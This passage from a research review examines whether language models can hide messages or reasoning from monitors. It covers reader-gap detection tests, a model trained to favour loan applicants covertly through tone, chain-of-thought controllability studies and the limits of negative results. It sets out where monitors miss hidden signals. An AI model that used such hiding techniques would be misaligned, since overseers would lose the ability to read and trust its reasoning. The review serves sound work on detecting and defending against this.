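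The measure also gave a positive gap, of 27 to 52 points, for all six signals planted in the loan summaries, including the two that rewording had barely affected. The largest gap was partly a measurement error, because the style of those summaries had lowered the sentinel's accuracy. Having the sentinel rewrite them in its own style beforehand raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 65.2% and cut the gap to about 35 points.

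That error illustrates the main difficulty. A gap appears whenever the receiver gets more out of a text than the sentinel does, which can happen because the sentinel is less capable. In one test with readable text, however, a smaller sentinel gained more than the receiver because it had more to learn, so the gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels of different abilities. For the strongest models, a trusted sentinel that is capable enough may be hard to find.

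The result also depends on the question the readers must answer. One experiment put the words of a solution into a cipher but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the models had to solve the problem, and large when they had to notice a remark in the enciphered words. Someone looking for a hidden message therefore needs some idea of what it might be about, as well as questions with known answers. The message must also affect the answers during the test, and both models must answer as well as they can.

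People might miss a message even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another Qwen model to favour some loan applicants through the tone of its summaries. The trained model and an untrained copy both made the right decision from these summaries about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. Their definition doesn't count this as steganography, because any capable model can respond to tone. However, a person checking a single summary might not notice the tone.

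### How well models control their reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can control their reasoning, a simpler skill that deliberate steganography would probably require. They gave 13 frontier models problems from well-known benchmarks, with instructions about what their reasoning could contain. A model might have to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome", or think entirely in capital letters. The full set has 14,076 tasks.

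Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. Larger models had more control, while harder problems and longer reasoning reduced it. Control also declined during reinforcement learning, more than tenfold in one open 7-billion-parameter model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate by at most 4 percentage points.

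A model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning is unlikely to manage choosing dozens of words according to a plan. Chen and colleagues also found that models had less control when they needed the reasoning to get the right answer, which is when a hidden calculation would be most useful.

But a code that emerges from training would be a habit, and a model can have a habit without being able to follow instructions about it. For example, Gemini's loan summaries became gloomier for English applicants although nobody told it to change its tone. Low scores on Chen and colleagues' tasks are therefore better evidence against codes that a model uses on purpose than against the kind that Alex Ray and Branwen described.

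Models have since become better at reasoning silently and at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining helps models solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase their control over the reasoning they do write. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning contains when asked to.

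The OpenAI result on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the decline that Chen and colleagues measured. Both could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. For example, training only on mathematics doesn't reward a model for following instructions about style, but other kinds of training might.

### Two opposing effects

As a model gets better at reasoning without writing out its steps, a hidden code becomes less useful to it. The code then helps only with longer calculations, which are harder to hide because the model has to write and read back more results without a mistake.

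This applies to steganographic reasoning much more than to messages. A different model, or the same model starting afresh from its own notes, would still need the text.

People who check a model's reasoning can see neither a silent step nor a hidden one, and both tests in this section would miss the silent one. Rewording the text doesn't affect work the model does silently. In the comparison of two readers, a receiver that already gets 90% right without the text can gain little from it, so the gap between the readers stays small.

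Better control has the opposite effect, because a model that can follow a rule about its wording while it solves a problem has part of the skill that steganographic reasoning needs. Its rollouts might also contain more wording that varies with a hidden fact. In the two-state model, this variation is a larger bias in the writer, which lets the reader learn its half of the code faster. But a model that can follow a rule on request would still need to learn a rule for hiding the fact, and reward would still have to favour hiding it over stating it.

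Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Silent reasoning probably matters more for long calculations because it removes part of the reason to hide them. Control probably matters more for short messages, which models can already hide fairly well when somebody gives them a code.

### What a clean record is worth

A negative test result is stronger evidence against a hidden code when the test was more likely to detect one. A negative result from a test with a 90% chance of detecting a code cuts the odds that one exists to a tenth of what they were, while one from a test with a 10% chance cuts them only to nine-tenths.

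Roger's study would probably have detected a code in the phrasing if it accounted for much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success at mathematics. It would probably have missed a code that the model rarely uses. Suppose a code turned a 50% chance of a right answer into certainty, but only on one problem in fifty. It would raise average accuracy by one percentage point, which is about the same as the uncertainty that Roger gives for each score. A code that affected something other than accuracy, such as which loan applicants a model favoured, wouldn't show up in a mathematics score.

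The published tests also cover few models. The tests described here on large production models come from Anthropic, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, dates from early 2025. Roger's method requires access to the base model, so outsiders generally can't repeat it on newer systems. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence that the models companies have tested don't rely heavily on coded phrasing, but weak evidence against short or rare messages and signals carried by meaning.

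Developers could make a negative result more informative by first planting codes of different sizes in a copy of the model and running the test on that copy. If the test then found nothing in the original model, that could rule out codes at least as large as the smallest one it detected in the copy.
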